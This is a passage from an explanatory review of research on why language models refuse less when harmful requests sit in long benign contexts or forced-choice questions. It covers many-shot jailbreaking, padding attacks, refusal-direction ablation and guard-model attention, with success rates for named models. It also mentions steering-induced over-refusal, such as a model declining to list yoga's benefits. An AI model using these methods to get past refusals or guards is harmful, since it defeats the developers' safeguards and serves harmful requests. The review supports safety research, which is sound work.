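# How context dilution and multiple-choice framing affect refusal in language models

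## What are refusal, context dilution and multiple-choice framing?

A language model refuses when it declines to give the harmful help a user requests. Developers train chat models to refuse, and most of these models turn down a short, plainly harmful request. But a model that refuses a request made on its own sometimes complies when the same request appears inside a long document or after many turns of conversation, or when the user lists several harmful answers and asks for one of them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse.

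The differences can be large. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o responded safely to 73.7% of test instructions shown alone and to 40.4% with a document attached, though the scoring was stricter when there was a document. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 300 harmful questions in Chinese. The model gave harmful help on 1.0% of them when they were open-ended and on 31.0% when they were forced-choice, meaning multiple-choice questions that ask the model to pick a listed option and include no option to decline.

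Context dilution is the hypothesis that a harmful request affects refusal less as it becomes a smaller part of the context, which is all the text a model reads before producing its next word. Multiple-choice framing changes what kind of answer the user will accept, so it can affect refusal without making the input longer.

### How models learn to refuse

A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and little in that stage teaches it to refuse requests. Developers add refusal afterwards, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example exchanges in which harmful requests are refused and harmless ones are answered. In preference training, the model produces several responses to one prompt, people or another model score them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. For each harmful prompt in *How I Aligned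 Your Model* (2026), for example, the model under training writes three answers of its own, and a system instruction forces a fourth response that refuses.

Refusal learned this way can depend heavily on how a request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked for identical technical information, one worded neutrally and one that sounded more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutral prompt in full and refused the other. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, attribute this to training that teaches a model when to refuse but little about which outputs are unsafe. For GPT-5, they replaced it with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe response gets zero reward however helpful it is. A model trained this way may give safe, general information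 where an older one would have refused. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes the same shift across the research field. This shift complicates measurement because a response that does not refuse may still be safe.

Requests in safety data are also typically short, direct and open-ended. *How I Aligned Your Model* adds short harmless requests to its training mix because the safety data would otherwise pair short task requests almost only with refusals. A model trained on such data could learn to treat a brief command as itself a reason to refuse, and a request buried in a report would then lack part of what prompts the model to refuse.

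There is some direct evidence that safety training on short examples does not fully carry over to long contexts, even when models also train on long documents. In *LongSafety* (not the project of the same name by Lu and colleagues), Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built safety training examples averaging 40,900 tokens, the units of text that models read, and a second version with the same questions and responses but without the long contexts. Two open models trained on the short version and general long-document data improved less on long-context safety than models trained on the full version.

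Safety tests have had the same bias as training. Lu and colleagues note that earlier safety benchmarks mostly posed a single query of at most a few hundred words. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about format, noting that refusal is a natural reply in an open-ended exchange but is not one of the options in a forced-choice question.

*Jailbroken* (2023), an influential early account, proposed two general reasons why safety training fails. One is mismatched generalization, where a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training never covered. Long documents fit that description well. The other is competing objectives, where training to follow instructions conflicts with training to avoid harm. Chen and colleagues interpret forced choice this way. Neither idea explains what happens inside the model, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language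 Models* (2025) still described the specific reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

### Tokens, the context window and attention

A token is a word or a piece of one. Before a chat model replies, the software around it joins the developer's instructions, any documents, the earlier turns and the new message into one sequence of tokens, with special markers between the speakers. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once.

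Inside the model, each token has an activation, a long list of numbers that successive layers revise. The model uses attention to weight earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Each layer runs many attention "heads" in parallel, and within each head the weights over all the readable tokens sum to one, whether there are a hundred tokens or ten thousand.

A 50-token request in a 10,000-token context is 0.5% of the text. If an attention head spread its weight evenly, the request would get 0.5% of the attention. This makes context dilution plausible but doesn't prove it, because heads learn to weight tokens very unevenly. A head that has learned to detect dangerous instructions could put most of its weight on those 50 tokens. Experiments are needed to show whether heads keep doing this as the context grows.

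Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and the trace becomes part of the context. A reasoning model can settle on refusal or compliance while writing the trace, whereas an ordinary chat model has to do so by the time it writes its first words. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five final responses for each trace. In all four models they studied, responses that shared a trace agreed with one another much more than responses that shared only the prompt. The trace can therefore influence whether the model refuses.

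### The refusal direction

Much of the research on mechanisms relies on a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. This gave them a candidate direction in activation space for each layer and token position they examined, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts.

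A difference between averages shows only that something in the model varies with harmfulness. Two interventions tested whether the direction also drives behaviour. The refusal component of an activation *h* is the dot product *h·r*, where *r* is the direction scaled to length one. It measures how far the activation points in that direction.

- **Removal** replaces *h* with *h* − (*h·r*)*r*, which sets the refusal component to zero and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Arditi and colleagues did this throughout the model while it answered 100 harmful requests. Models that had refused nearly all of them now refused far fewer and produced unsafe text.
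- **Addition** pushes activations along the direction while the model reads a harmless request. On 100 such requests the models began to refuse. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The removal test indicates that refusal depends on the direction, and the addition test indicates that the direction is enough to produce refusal. The pattern held in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) repeated both tests on a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B. Removal raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and addition cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. In the four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, removal raised compliance with harmful requests less reliably than in chat models, and it typically lowered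 scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. The two studies used different models, prompts and scoring, so their figures are not directly comparable.

The "refusal direction" is named for what it does, but Arditi and colleagues caution that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. The method for finding it also varies between studies. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts requests the model refused with requests it did not refuse. The 2026 paper checks both interventions on multiple-choice as well as open-ended prompts.

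The refusal direction probably doesn't fully explain refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derives directions for 11 sets of refusals and finds that they differ. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. Still, steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The literature review in *Minionese* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models appear to represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model may represent a request as harmful and still comply.

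Zhao and colleagues, whose work is mainly about an attack on reasoning models, used the refusal component to state a narrower version of context dilution. They use the term refusal dilution to mean that the internal signal that drives refusal weakens as benign text or reasoning accumulates. Context dilution can occur without refusal dilution, since a model might refuse less in long contexts for some other reason while its refusal component stays high.

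### Attack success rate and non-refusal rate

Studies of refusal report two main numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests where a judge rules that the model gave harmful help. The non-refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model did not explicitly refuse, whether or not its answer was useful.

They differ when a model neither refuses nor helps. In an invented example, a researcher sends a model 100 harmful requests, first alone and then with padding, which is text that lengthens a prompt without changing the request.

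| Condition | Refused | Gave harmful help | Neither | Non-refusal rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 80 | 15 | 5 | 20% | 15% |
| Request with padding | 50 | 15 | 35 | 50% | 15% |

Responses in the "neither" column might summarize the padding, ramble, or make harmless general remarks. Padding has made the model much less safe as measured by non-refusal rate, but it has not changed the ASR. The most likely explanation is that the model lost track of the request. Reports sometimes merge the two measures. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models, takes "refusal accuracy" from a label that records only whether the model refused, then equates it with one minus ASR. That convention would give an ASR of 50% for the padded row above.

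Since a study can involve thousands of responses, the judge is usually a program. The simplest judges search for stock phrases of apology. Arditi and colleagues added a second, model-based score because phrase-matching cannot tell whether a response is coherent or harmful. Other judges are language models that read the request and the response and return a label. *WildGuard* (2024), a common choice, was trained on 86,759 items that include both direct and adversarial prompts. The judge from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) uses a rubric, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces. It records whether the model refused and rates how convincing and how specific the response was, each on a scale of one to five. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* also found that earlier automated judges had greatly overstated how well jailbreaks work.

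Judges differ in what they count as success. HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard test set, contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only. Its main judge counts a clear attempt as a success even when the content is wrong, because the test is meant to measure willingness separately from skill. A StrongREJECT-style judge would mark down the same response if it were vague. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) finds that the choice of judge can change a study's conclusion, and that ambiguous non-refusals are especially hard to classify. Long contexts may well produce more such responses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue more broadly that many published ASR comparisons are between unlike quantities.

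Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, need a different score. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) presents a test set of 110 base tasks in 11 categories of harm, with variants bringing the total to 440. It gives partial credit for each completed step of a harmful task and reports refusals separately. Its refusal judge reads every message the agent writes, since an agent sometimes declines only after it has used several tools.

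A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, which contains almost no information. Chen and colleagues do not count a letter alone as a successful attack. The response must also show a preference for a harmful option, justify it, or otherwise give harmful help.

### Length, earlier turns and the form of the answer

Writers often conflate three features of a prompt that can vary independently. Length is the number of tokens in the context. Conversation history is the earlier user and assistant turns, which the model reads along with the current message. Answer format is the form of answer the user asks for, whether free text, a choice among options, or a single letter. For example, a long document can arrive in one turn, a six-turn conversation can be very short, and a forced-choice question can be shorter than an ordinary email.

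An experimenter can isolate the effect of length by adding padding while keeping the request fixed. Every added turn also adds tokens, so to isolate the effect of history, the experimenter has to compare a multi-turn conversation with a single message of equal length. To isolate the effect of answer format, the experimenter should present the same request with and without answer options, and ideally also with an option that lets the model decline.

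Few well-known benchmarks separate the features so cleanly. Mazeika and colleagues found a considerably higher attack success rate (ASR) on requests that came with accompanying text, but those requests differed from the ones without it. Lu and colleagues used documents on the same sensitive topic as the instruction, so they changed the context's subject matter as well as its length. They also placed the instruction before the document in one run and after it in another, and counted a case as safe only if both responses were safe. A model that was safe 73.7% of the time in each position, with independent failures, would score about 54% under that rule even if the document had no effect. GPT-4o scored lower than that, at 40.4%, which points to a real decline, though a smaller one than the drop in the headline figures. Huang and colleagues tested long contexts with multiple-choice questions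 that included a safe response, so their scores reflect both answer format and context length.

Research on these features began separately. In 2023 the "Fake Alignment" study compared models' safety on multiple-choice and open-ended questions. According to Arditi and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues derived a steering direction from multiple-choice examples that same year, and it controlled refusal in multiple-choice answers but not in longer writing. Huang and colleagues credit many-shot jailbreaking, a 2024 attack that uses very long prompts, with first exposing the safety problem in long contexts. HarmBench, StrongREJECT and the refusal direction also date from 2024. The claim of refusal dilution followed in 2025, and Chen and colleagues compared 14 models under forced choice in 2026.

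## Do models refuse less when a harmful request sits in a long benign text?

Some models do, but the published results don't support a general rule. In one experiment, padding more than doubled the attack success rate (ASR) on a small open model and made no measurable difference to two others. In tests of agents, padding made one model refuse more and another refuse less. The experiments also differ in the added text, the accompanying instructions and the definition of failure, so these differences, rather than length, may explain some of the disagreement.

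### From harmful examples to harmless padding

Research on this question began with many-shot jailbreaking, an attack in which the long text is itself harmful. The attack puts a harmful request after a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with other harmful requests. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) tested it on Claude 2.0, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and other models of that period. Five exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On one set of requests, the rate of harmful responses was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens.

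Compliance rose with the number of examples, *n*, along a power law:

−E[log *P*] = *C*/*n*ᵅ + *K*

Here *P* is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful response, and E is the average over test requests. The left side gets smaller as harmful responses become more likely. *C* sets the starting level, *α* sets how quickly extra examples take effect, and *K* is the floor the curve approaches. As an invented case, suppose *α* is 0.5, *K* is zero, and a model gives the harmful answer to a yes/no question 2% of the time after 4 examples. The formula then predicts about 14% after 16 examples and 38% after 64.

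Anil and colleagues found curves of the same shape when the examples were ordinary tasks, such as trivia and logic questions. They therefore interpreted the attack as in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples, as expected if the attack relies on a general ability to learn from context. Standard safety training made harmful responses less likely when there were few examples, but it did not reduce *α*, so enough examples could still overcome the training.

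On this account, a long context matters because it has room for many examples. One of their experiments supports this. It paired deception-related requests with examples from other categories. Examples from a broad mix of categories worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples from a single unrelated category failed. The mixed and single-category prompts both contained many examples, so length alone was not enough.

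Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They posed 50 harmful queries to Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models after up to 128,000 tokens of other text. In some runs this text was harmful questions and answers, as in the original attack, and in others it was harmless questions and answers, one exchange repeated many times, ordinary prose, or meaningless placeholder text.

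The harmless material often produced an ASR as high as the harmful examples did. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers produced a higher ASR than harmful ones at every length, and meaningless text produced one at least as high as the harmful examples. Kim and colleagues also filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples, and found that ASR depended mainly on context length and much less on the number of examples.

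Their results are weaker evidence for context dilution than that conclusion suggests. ASR did not rise steadily with length. With question-and-answer padding, it typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the longest context the model could accept. With ordinary prose, the first peak came at roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Dilution alone predicts a steady rise, because each token of padding makes a fixed request a smaller share of the context.

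The main runs also included an instruction that itself encouraged compliance, which Kim and colleagues chose because it showed the rise and fall most clearly. When they used a harmless instruction instead, with harmful examples as the padding, the models mostly resisted until the context was close to its maximum length. The main runs therefore measure how padding changes the effect of a jailbreak already in the prompt, not how padding affects a plain request.

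Kim and colleagues discarded queries that models answered under the harmless instruction with no padding, to make sure that the remaining 50 were clearly harmful. This filter is sensible, but it means that ASR on a plain request starts near zero and has little room to fall. They repeated each run five times with the examples in a different order, and their error bars show the variation between those runs, but not how much the results might change with a different set of 50 queries. At rates near 50%, two conditions with 50 separate queries each would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to exceed ordinary sampling error.

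One comparison suggests that instruction tuning changes how padding affects models. Before tuning, Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable after harmful examples and resisted harmless ones, as in-context learning predicts. After tuning, it resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable after harmless ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that a long series of answered questions teaches a model to answer the next one too. That could explain the effect of harmless questions and answers, but not why meaningless prose also made models more vulnerable.

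### Benign text around 80 harmful requests

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) surround a harmful request with harmless text on a related subject. They tested this attack on 80 behaviours from HarmBench and used HarmBench's classifier to decide whether each response was harmful. They did not add a separate instruction to encourage compliance, so their comparison is closer to a test of dilution alone than the main runs by Kim and colleagues.

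With only 80 requests, one request is worth 1.25 percentage points, and chance alone can produce fairly large differences. If *p*₁ is the ASR without padding and *p*₂ is the ASR with it, the standard error of the difference is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/80 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/80]

For Llama-3.1-8B, with rates of 0.237 and 0.588, this comes to 0.073. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 14 points either way. The same calculation for all four models gives these intervals:

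| Model | ASR without padding | ASR with padding | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | +35.1 | +21 to +49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | +18.8 | +5 to +33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | +6 | −8 to +20 |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | −3.5 | −19 to +12 |

The increases for Llama and Qwen exceed sampling error. The changes for Gemini and Mistral are within it, so the true effect on each could be zero or moderate in either direction.

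The formula treats the two conditions as separate samples, although both used the same 80 requests. A paired analysis, which counts the requests whose outcome changed, could give narrower intervals. It would probably not change the conclusion about Gemini, because its six-point difference is only about five requests out of 80. Even if five requests switched from safe to harmful and none switched back, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in 16.

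Shah and colleagues also report the non-refusal rate, which they measured by checking whether each response began with a stock refusal phrase. This rate was higher than the ASR, and on Mistral it kept rising with length while the ASR fell. They attribute the Mistral result to declining ability. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports an extreme gap between such measures. For attacks in less widely used languages, keyword matching gave an average ASR of 96.0%, compared with 2.7% from a model-based judge.

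The position of the request also mattered. Shah and colleagues kept the context at 20,000 tokens and varied where the request appeared. Llama's attack success rate and non-refusal rate both fell steadily as the request moved from the beginning to the end. Qwen also refused more often when the request came last. When the request was near the middle, Qwen refused least but also helped least with the harmful task, probably because it often overlooked the request. A browser agent based on GPT-4o was also safer when the harmful goal came at the end.

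These results count against the simplest version of context dilution, because moving the request within a 20,000-token context changed the models' behavior without changing the request's share of the text. Shah and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to nearby text when they generate a reply. They also note that in safety training, a refusal usually directly follows the harmful request. When the request comes at the end of a long document, the model's reply also directly follows it.

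### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Agents accumulate long contexts in normal use as they read pages and receive results from software tools. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded tasks from AgentHarm with up to 200,000 tokens. They used the easiest version of 44 harmful tasks, with a hint and detailed instructions, to reduce the effect of task difficulty. They also gave the agents benign tasks, which makes it possible to check whether a drop in harmful behaviour reflects better safety or a model that can no longer do the work.

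When random tokens followed the task description, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Its score fell from 80% to 40% on benign tasks and to about a third of the original level on harmful ones. Refusals can't account for all of the decline on harmful tasks, because the model also got worse at benign ones. At 800,000 tokens, the model refused less than at 200,000, but its ability kept declining.

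Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate instead fell from an initial level of about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. Its abstract gives a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while its results section gives half the original level, or about 40%. Either drop would exceed sampling error for 44 tasks, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. Grok did not become more capable of causing harm as it refused less. Its score on benign tasks had fallen to zero by 200,000 tokens, and its performance on harmful tasks had dropped severely between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

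GPT-5 refused at a very high rate at all lengths tested, up to 150,000 tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues used a different judge and a stricter refusal test for GPT-5 because the standard judge missed cases where GPT-5 offered a harmless alternative, so its refusal rate is not strictly comparable with those of the other models. DeepSeek-V3.1's results most closely match context dilution. Up to 50,000 tokens, its score on harmful tasks rose while its refusals decreased slightly. Near its maximum context length, refusals jumped and the harmful score returned to roughly its starting level. Its score on benign tasks fell by only 10 points.

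A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become more sensitive to harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals they recorded, and *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) makes this more plausible. It later tested models on harmless questions that contained a false premise. Claude Haiku refused none of them at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. Sonnet 5's refusal rate reached 78.8% at 512,000 tokens. Long contexts can evidently cause refusals even without a harmful request.

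The position of the padding affected agents too. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast kept more of their ability on harmful tasks when the padding came before the task, which put the task near the end. In the chat tests by Shah and colleagues, however, a request at the end led to less harmful help. These findings can both be true, because a request near the end may be easier to recognize as harmful and also easier to carry out. Whether the score goes up or down would then depend on which of these two abilities limits the model in a particular test.

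The table below compares the main experiments on length. The row for Lu and colleagues refers to *LongSafety*, the benchmark of instructions with attached documents introduced earlier.

| Study | Models | Added text | Length | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral 7B | Harmful examples | Up to about 70,000 tokens | More harmful responses as examples increased |
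| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen 2.5 | Harmful, harmless, repeated or meaningless text | Up to 128,000 tokens | ASR rose, fell and rose again |
| Shah and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Harmless text on a related subject | 20,000 tokens in the position tests | ASR rose on Llama and Qwen, with no clear change on the other two |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1, Grok 4 Fast | Random tokens, fiction, related text or other tasks | Mostly up to 200,000 tokens | Refusal rose, fell or stayed high, depending on the model |
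| Lu and colleagues | 16 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 | Documents on the same sensitive subject | 5,424 words on average | Safety fell on every model |

### Does the padding have to be on topic?

Kim and colleagues found that meaningless text could raise the attack success rate (ASR) as much as harmful examples did, but Shah and colleagues found that random material had much less effect than text related to the request. If length were the main cause, the subject of the padding should make little difference.

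Neither experiment cleanly isolates the effect of the padding's subject. Shah and colleagues compared relevant and irrelevant padding only on Llama-3.1-8B. The relevant padding was fluent explanatory prose and the irrelevant padding was random content in HTML, the code used for web pages, so a difference between the two could come from the subject or from the contrast between prose and code. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the instruction that encouraged compliance could explain much of the result, whatever the padding contained.

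Lu and colleagues ran a better controlled test on 400 of their cases. They paired each instruction with its original document, a document about a different safety issue, or randomly chosen words, all of the same length. All four models, two from the GPT-4o family and two from the Llama 3.1 family, were least safe with the original document. The unrelated documents and random words gave similar results. The document's subject affected safety considerably more in the GPT-4o models than in the Llama models.

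Lu and colleagues then varied the length of the context in a separate test of 200 cases. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the context grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words of relevant text, then changed little. Length alone doesn't easily explain this, since most of the dilution came after those 500 words. However, Lu and colleagues built the shorter contexts from the paragraphs most closely related to the safety issue, and added less relevant ones as the context grew. This decline in relevance could have partly hidden a harmful effect of length on the GPT-4o models.

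Another test comes from work on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents and gives them to a model with the user's question. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions: no documents, documents that contained the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random documents on safe subjects. If length alone weakened safety, the random documents should have increased harmful responses.

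Random documents produced the safest behaviour on all five models. Gemma-3-12B gave correct answers to 25.7% of the harmful questions with no documents, 8.7% with on-topic documents and 2.0% with random documents. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 15.9%, 17.3% and 2.3%. On a separate measure of harmfulness, on-topic documents made Qwen clearly less safe and Phi-4 slightly less safe, while the other three models stayed near or below their rates with no documents.

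With random documents, models often refused because the documents did not contain the requested information, so these results don't show that random text strengthens safety training. The models seem to have understood the task as answering from the documents provided. Indira Saravanan and Fraser count these refusals separately from refusals on safety grounds, since a model that only fails to find an answer might give one if it had better documents. The experiment does show that adding benign text alone doesn't make these models less safe, at least when they treat that text as their source.

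Related text is probably more dangerous than unrelated text for many models, though refusals can also drop without it. Related documents may make a harmful answer look like an ordinary summary or explanation, or they may prompt the model to recall harmful information from its training. Indira Saravanan and Fraser describe a response from Qwen that fits the second possibility. The response stated that the documents lacked the answer, then supplied one anyway. Shah and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention, in which related text, unlike unrelated text, draws weight away from the request.

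### Total length and the share that is harmful

Padding a harmful request with benign text makes the context longer and the harmful share of it smaller. Context dilution is a claim only about the share, so testing it separately requires a condition in which the context gets longer while the harmful share stays the same.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) studied 15 guard models, which are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe, usually so that other software can block the unsafe text. They placed unsafe passages in neutral encyclopedia text and measured how many the guards still flagged. In a second set of tests, they repeated the unsafe passage until it filled the whole context.

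With neutral text, the detection rate fell from 76.0% at about 250 words to 25.1% at about 32,000. With repeated unsafe text, it fell from 85.4% to 67.5%. These are declines of 51 and 18 points, so a decline about a third as large occurred even without dilution. The fraction is approximate because repetition gives a guard many chances to notice the unsafe passage, which may offset some of the effect of length. As contexts grew, the guards missed more harmful content, but their accuracy on safe text hardly changed on average.

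The guard-model results are the most direct behavioural evidence for dilution, but guard models are classifiers. A guard model has to judge all the text it reads, while a chat model has to identify and answer the user's request. A chat model may give that request special weight even when it is a tiny part of the context. The guard results therefore make dilution in chat models more plausible but don't establish it.

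*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) lengthened the harmful material that users supplied, rather than benign text, while barely changing its meaning. Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo gave slightly fewer harmful responses, mostly because they produced confused ones, such as requests that the user stop repeating the material. Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave considerably more harmful responses when the input approached its maximum length.

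Dilution can't explain the increase on Llama, because the added text was harmful too. Kim and colleagues also saw the attack success rate (ASR) rise near the maximum length on Llama and Qwen models. Some of the failures attributed to dilution may therefore reflect a more general breakdown as a model nears its context limit. However, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused more as it approached its limit, so this breakdown doesn't always make a model less safe.

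### Results on newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), which mainly presents a new attack, retested some of the earlier methods for comparison on models including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5. On these five, the padding method from Shah and colleagues had an average ASR between 0.5% and 3%.

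This is a much lower rate than Shah and colleagues reported, but the retest isn't a full replication. Its prompts averaged only about 3,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 in the original position tests. It also has no results for the same requests without padding, so it can't show whether padding changed anything. In the retest, Qwen2.5-7B, which Shah and colleagues had also tested, had an ASR of 30% on 80 HarmBench requests, between the 23.7% they found without padding and the 42.5% they found with it. With so few requests, the new figure is compatible with either. At this length, the method may have had little effect even on a model that was vulnerable in the original study.

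The retest of many-shot jailbreaking used 256 harmful examples and much longer prompts, often around 100,000 tokens. Some newer models remained vulnerable. The average ASR was 68.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 2.5% on both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5 and zero on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The harmful examples both fill the context and demonstrate compliance, so the result is weak evidence about whether the same models would refuse less after 100,000 tokens of harmless text.

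*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests models on harmful aims that they have to piece together from fragments. A model that fails to refuse may not have recognized the aim, whereas in the padding experiments the request is explicit. A direct test of dilution on current models would place explicit requests in harmless padding of several lengths, include an unpadded condition, and check the models' ordinary ability. Hadeliya and colleagues came closest to that design, and the direction of the effect differed among the four models they tested.

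## What changes inside a model as the context grows?

At least in guard models, attention to a harmful passage falls as more benign text surrounds it. In two reasoning models, the refusal component fell as harmless reasoning built up. It is less clear whether the first change causes the second, or whether either explains why models comply. When a model reasons about the harmful request itself, its refusal signal can stay high for most of the trace and then drop within the last few tokens, which gradual dilution doesn't predict.

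### A toy calculation

Dilution is supposed to work by having benign text take attention weight away from the request. Later activations would then carry less information about the request, so the refusal component would be smaller and the model would be more likely to comply.

The way attention heads calculate weights makes the first step plausible. Each head computes a score for every token it can attend to, then converts the scores into weights with the softmax function. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of these values over all those tokens. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) gives the full formula.

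As an illustration, suppose a request has *m* tokens, *n* benign tokens surround it, and each request token scores *s* points higher than each benign one. The request's share of the weight is

share = *m*·eˢ / (*m*·eˢ + *n*)

For a 20-token request, the share depends on *n* and *s* as follows:

| Benign tokens (*n*) | Share if *s* = 2 | Share if *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | Over 99.9% |
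| 1,000 | 13% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 81% |

With 10,000 extra benign tokens, the share of attention a head gives the request falls almost to zero if the request's score advantage, *s*, is small, but barely changes if *s* is large. To keep that share constant while the benign text grows a hundredfold, *s* has to rise by ln 100, or about 4.6.

The formula predicts a steady decline as the context grows, regardless of what the benign text contains or where the request appears. The padding experiments don't fit this well, because the subject of the text and the position of the request both mattered. A real model has many heads, whose scores differ and depend on content and position. For example, text on a related subject might score nearly as high as the request, which would make *s* smaller.

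The formula also covers only the request's own tokens. The activations of later tokens can carry information about the request too, and a reasoning model may restate the request in its trace. Low attention to the original words therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the information.

### Attention to unsafe passages in guard models

The best measurements of the first step come from guard models. In the *LongGuard* experiments, Chen and colleagues showed that guards miss more unsafe passages in longer texts. They also recorded attention inside six of the guards, taking the token from which each guard produces its verdict and averaging that token's attention weights over all heads and layers.

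As the context grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the weight on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the whole context, the weight on unsafe text was higher at 32,000 words than at 250. The guards' preference for "unsafe" over "safe" shrank in the first case and did not consistently decline in the second.

As the context grew 128-fold, attention to the unsafe passage fell by between 67% and 80%. This is much weaker dilution than a head that spread its attention evenly would show, since it would have lost over 99% of its attention to a passage of fixed length. The top 5% of heads supplied between 28% and 52% of all attention to the unsafe passage.

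Chen and colleagues then tested whether attention affects detection. They selected the 5% of heads that most consistently attended more to the unsafe passage than to the text around it, and multiplied those heads' attention to the passage by two, four and eight. Detection rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points, respectively. The same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention in the selected heads therefore has some causal influence on detection.

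This influence is small, though. Hiding everything except the unsafe passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%, more than three times the gain from the largest boost. Hiding the passage and keeping an equal amount of the surrounding text cut detection to 24.0%, so the gain didn't come just from a shorter input. Either many other heads matter too, or benign text also affects the verdict in ways that have little to do with how much attention the passage gets.

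### The refusal component during long reasoning

Zhao and colleagues proposed refusal dilution to explain a jailbreak that gets a reasoning model to work at length on a harmless task before it answers a harmful request. In their account, tokens that express harmful intent raise the refusal component and benign tokens lower it, so enough harmless reasoning would push the component below the level at which the model refuses.

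To test this, they measured the refusal component (*R*) of the last token's activation in Qwen3-14B. Every prompt contained the same harmless task, along with a harmless request, a harmful request, or a harmful request inside an older jailbreak. They had the model produce 47,000 tokens of reasoning about the task, then cut material from the middle to make five shorter versions, the shortest about 1,000 tokens long.

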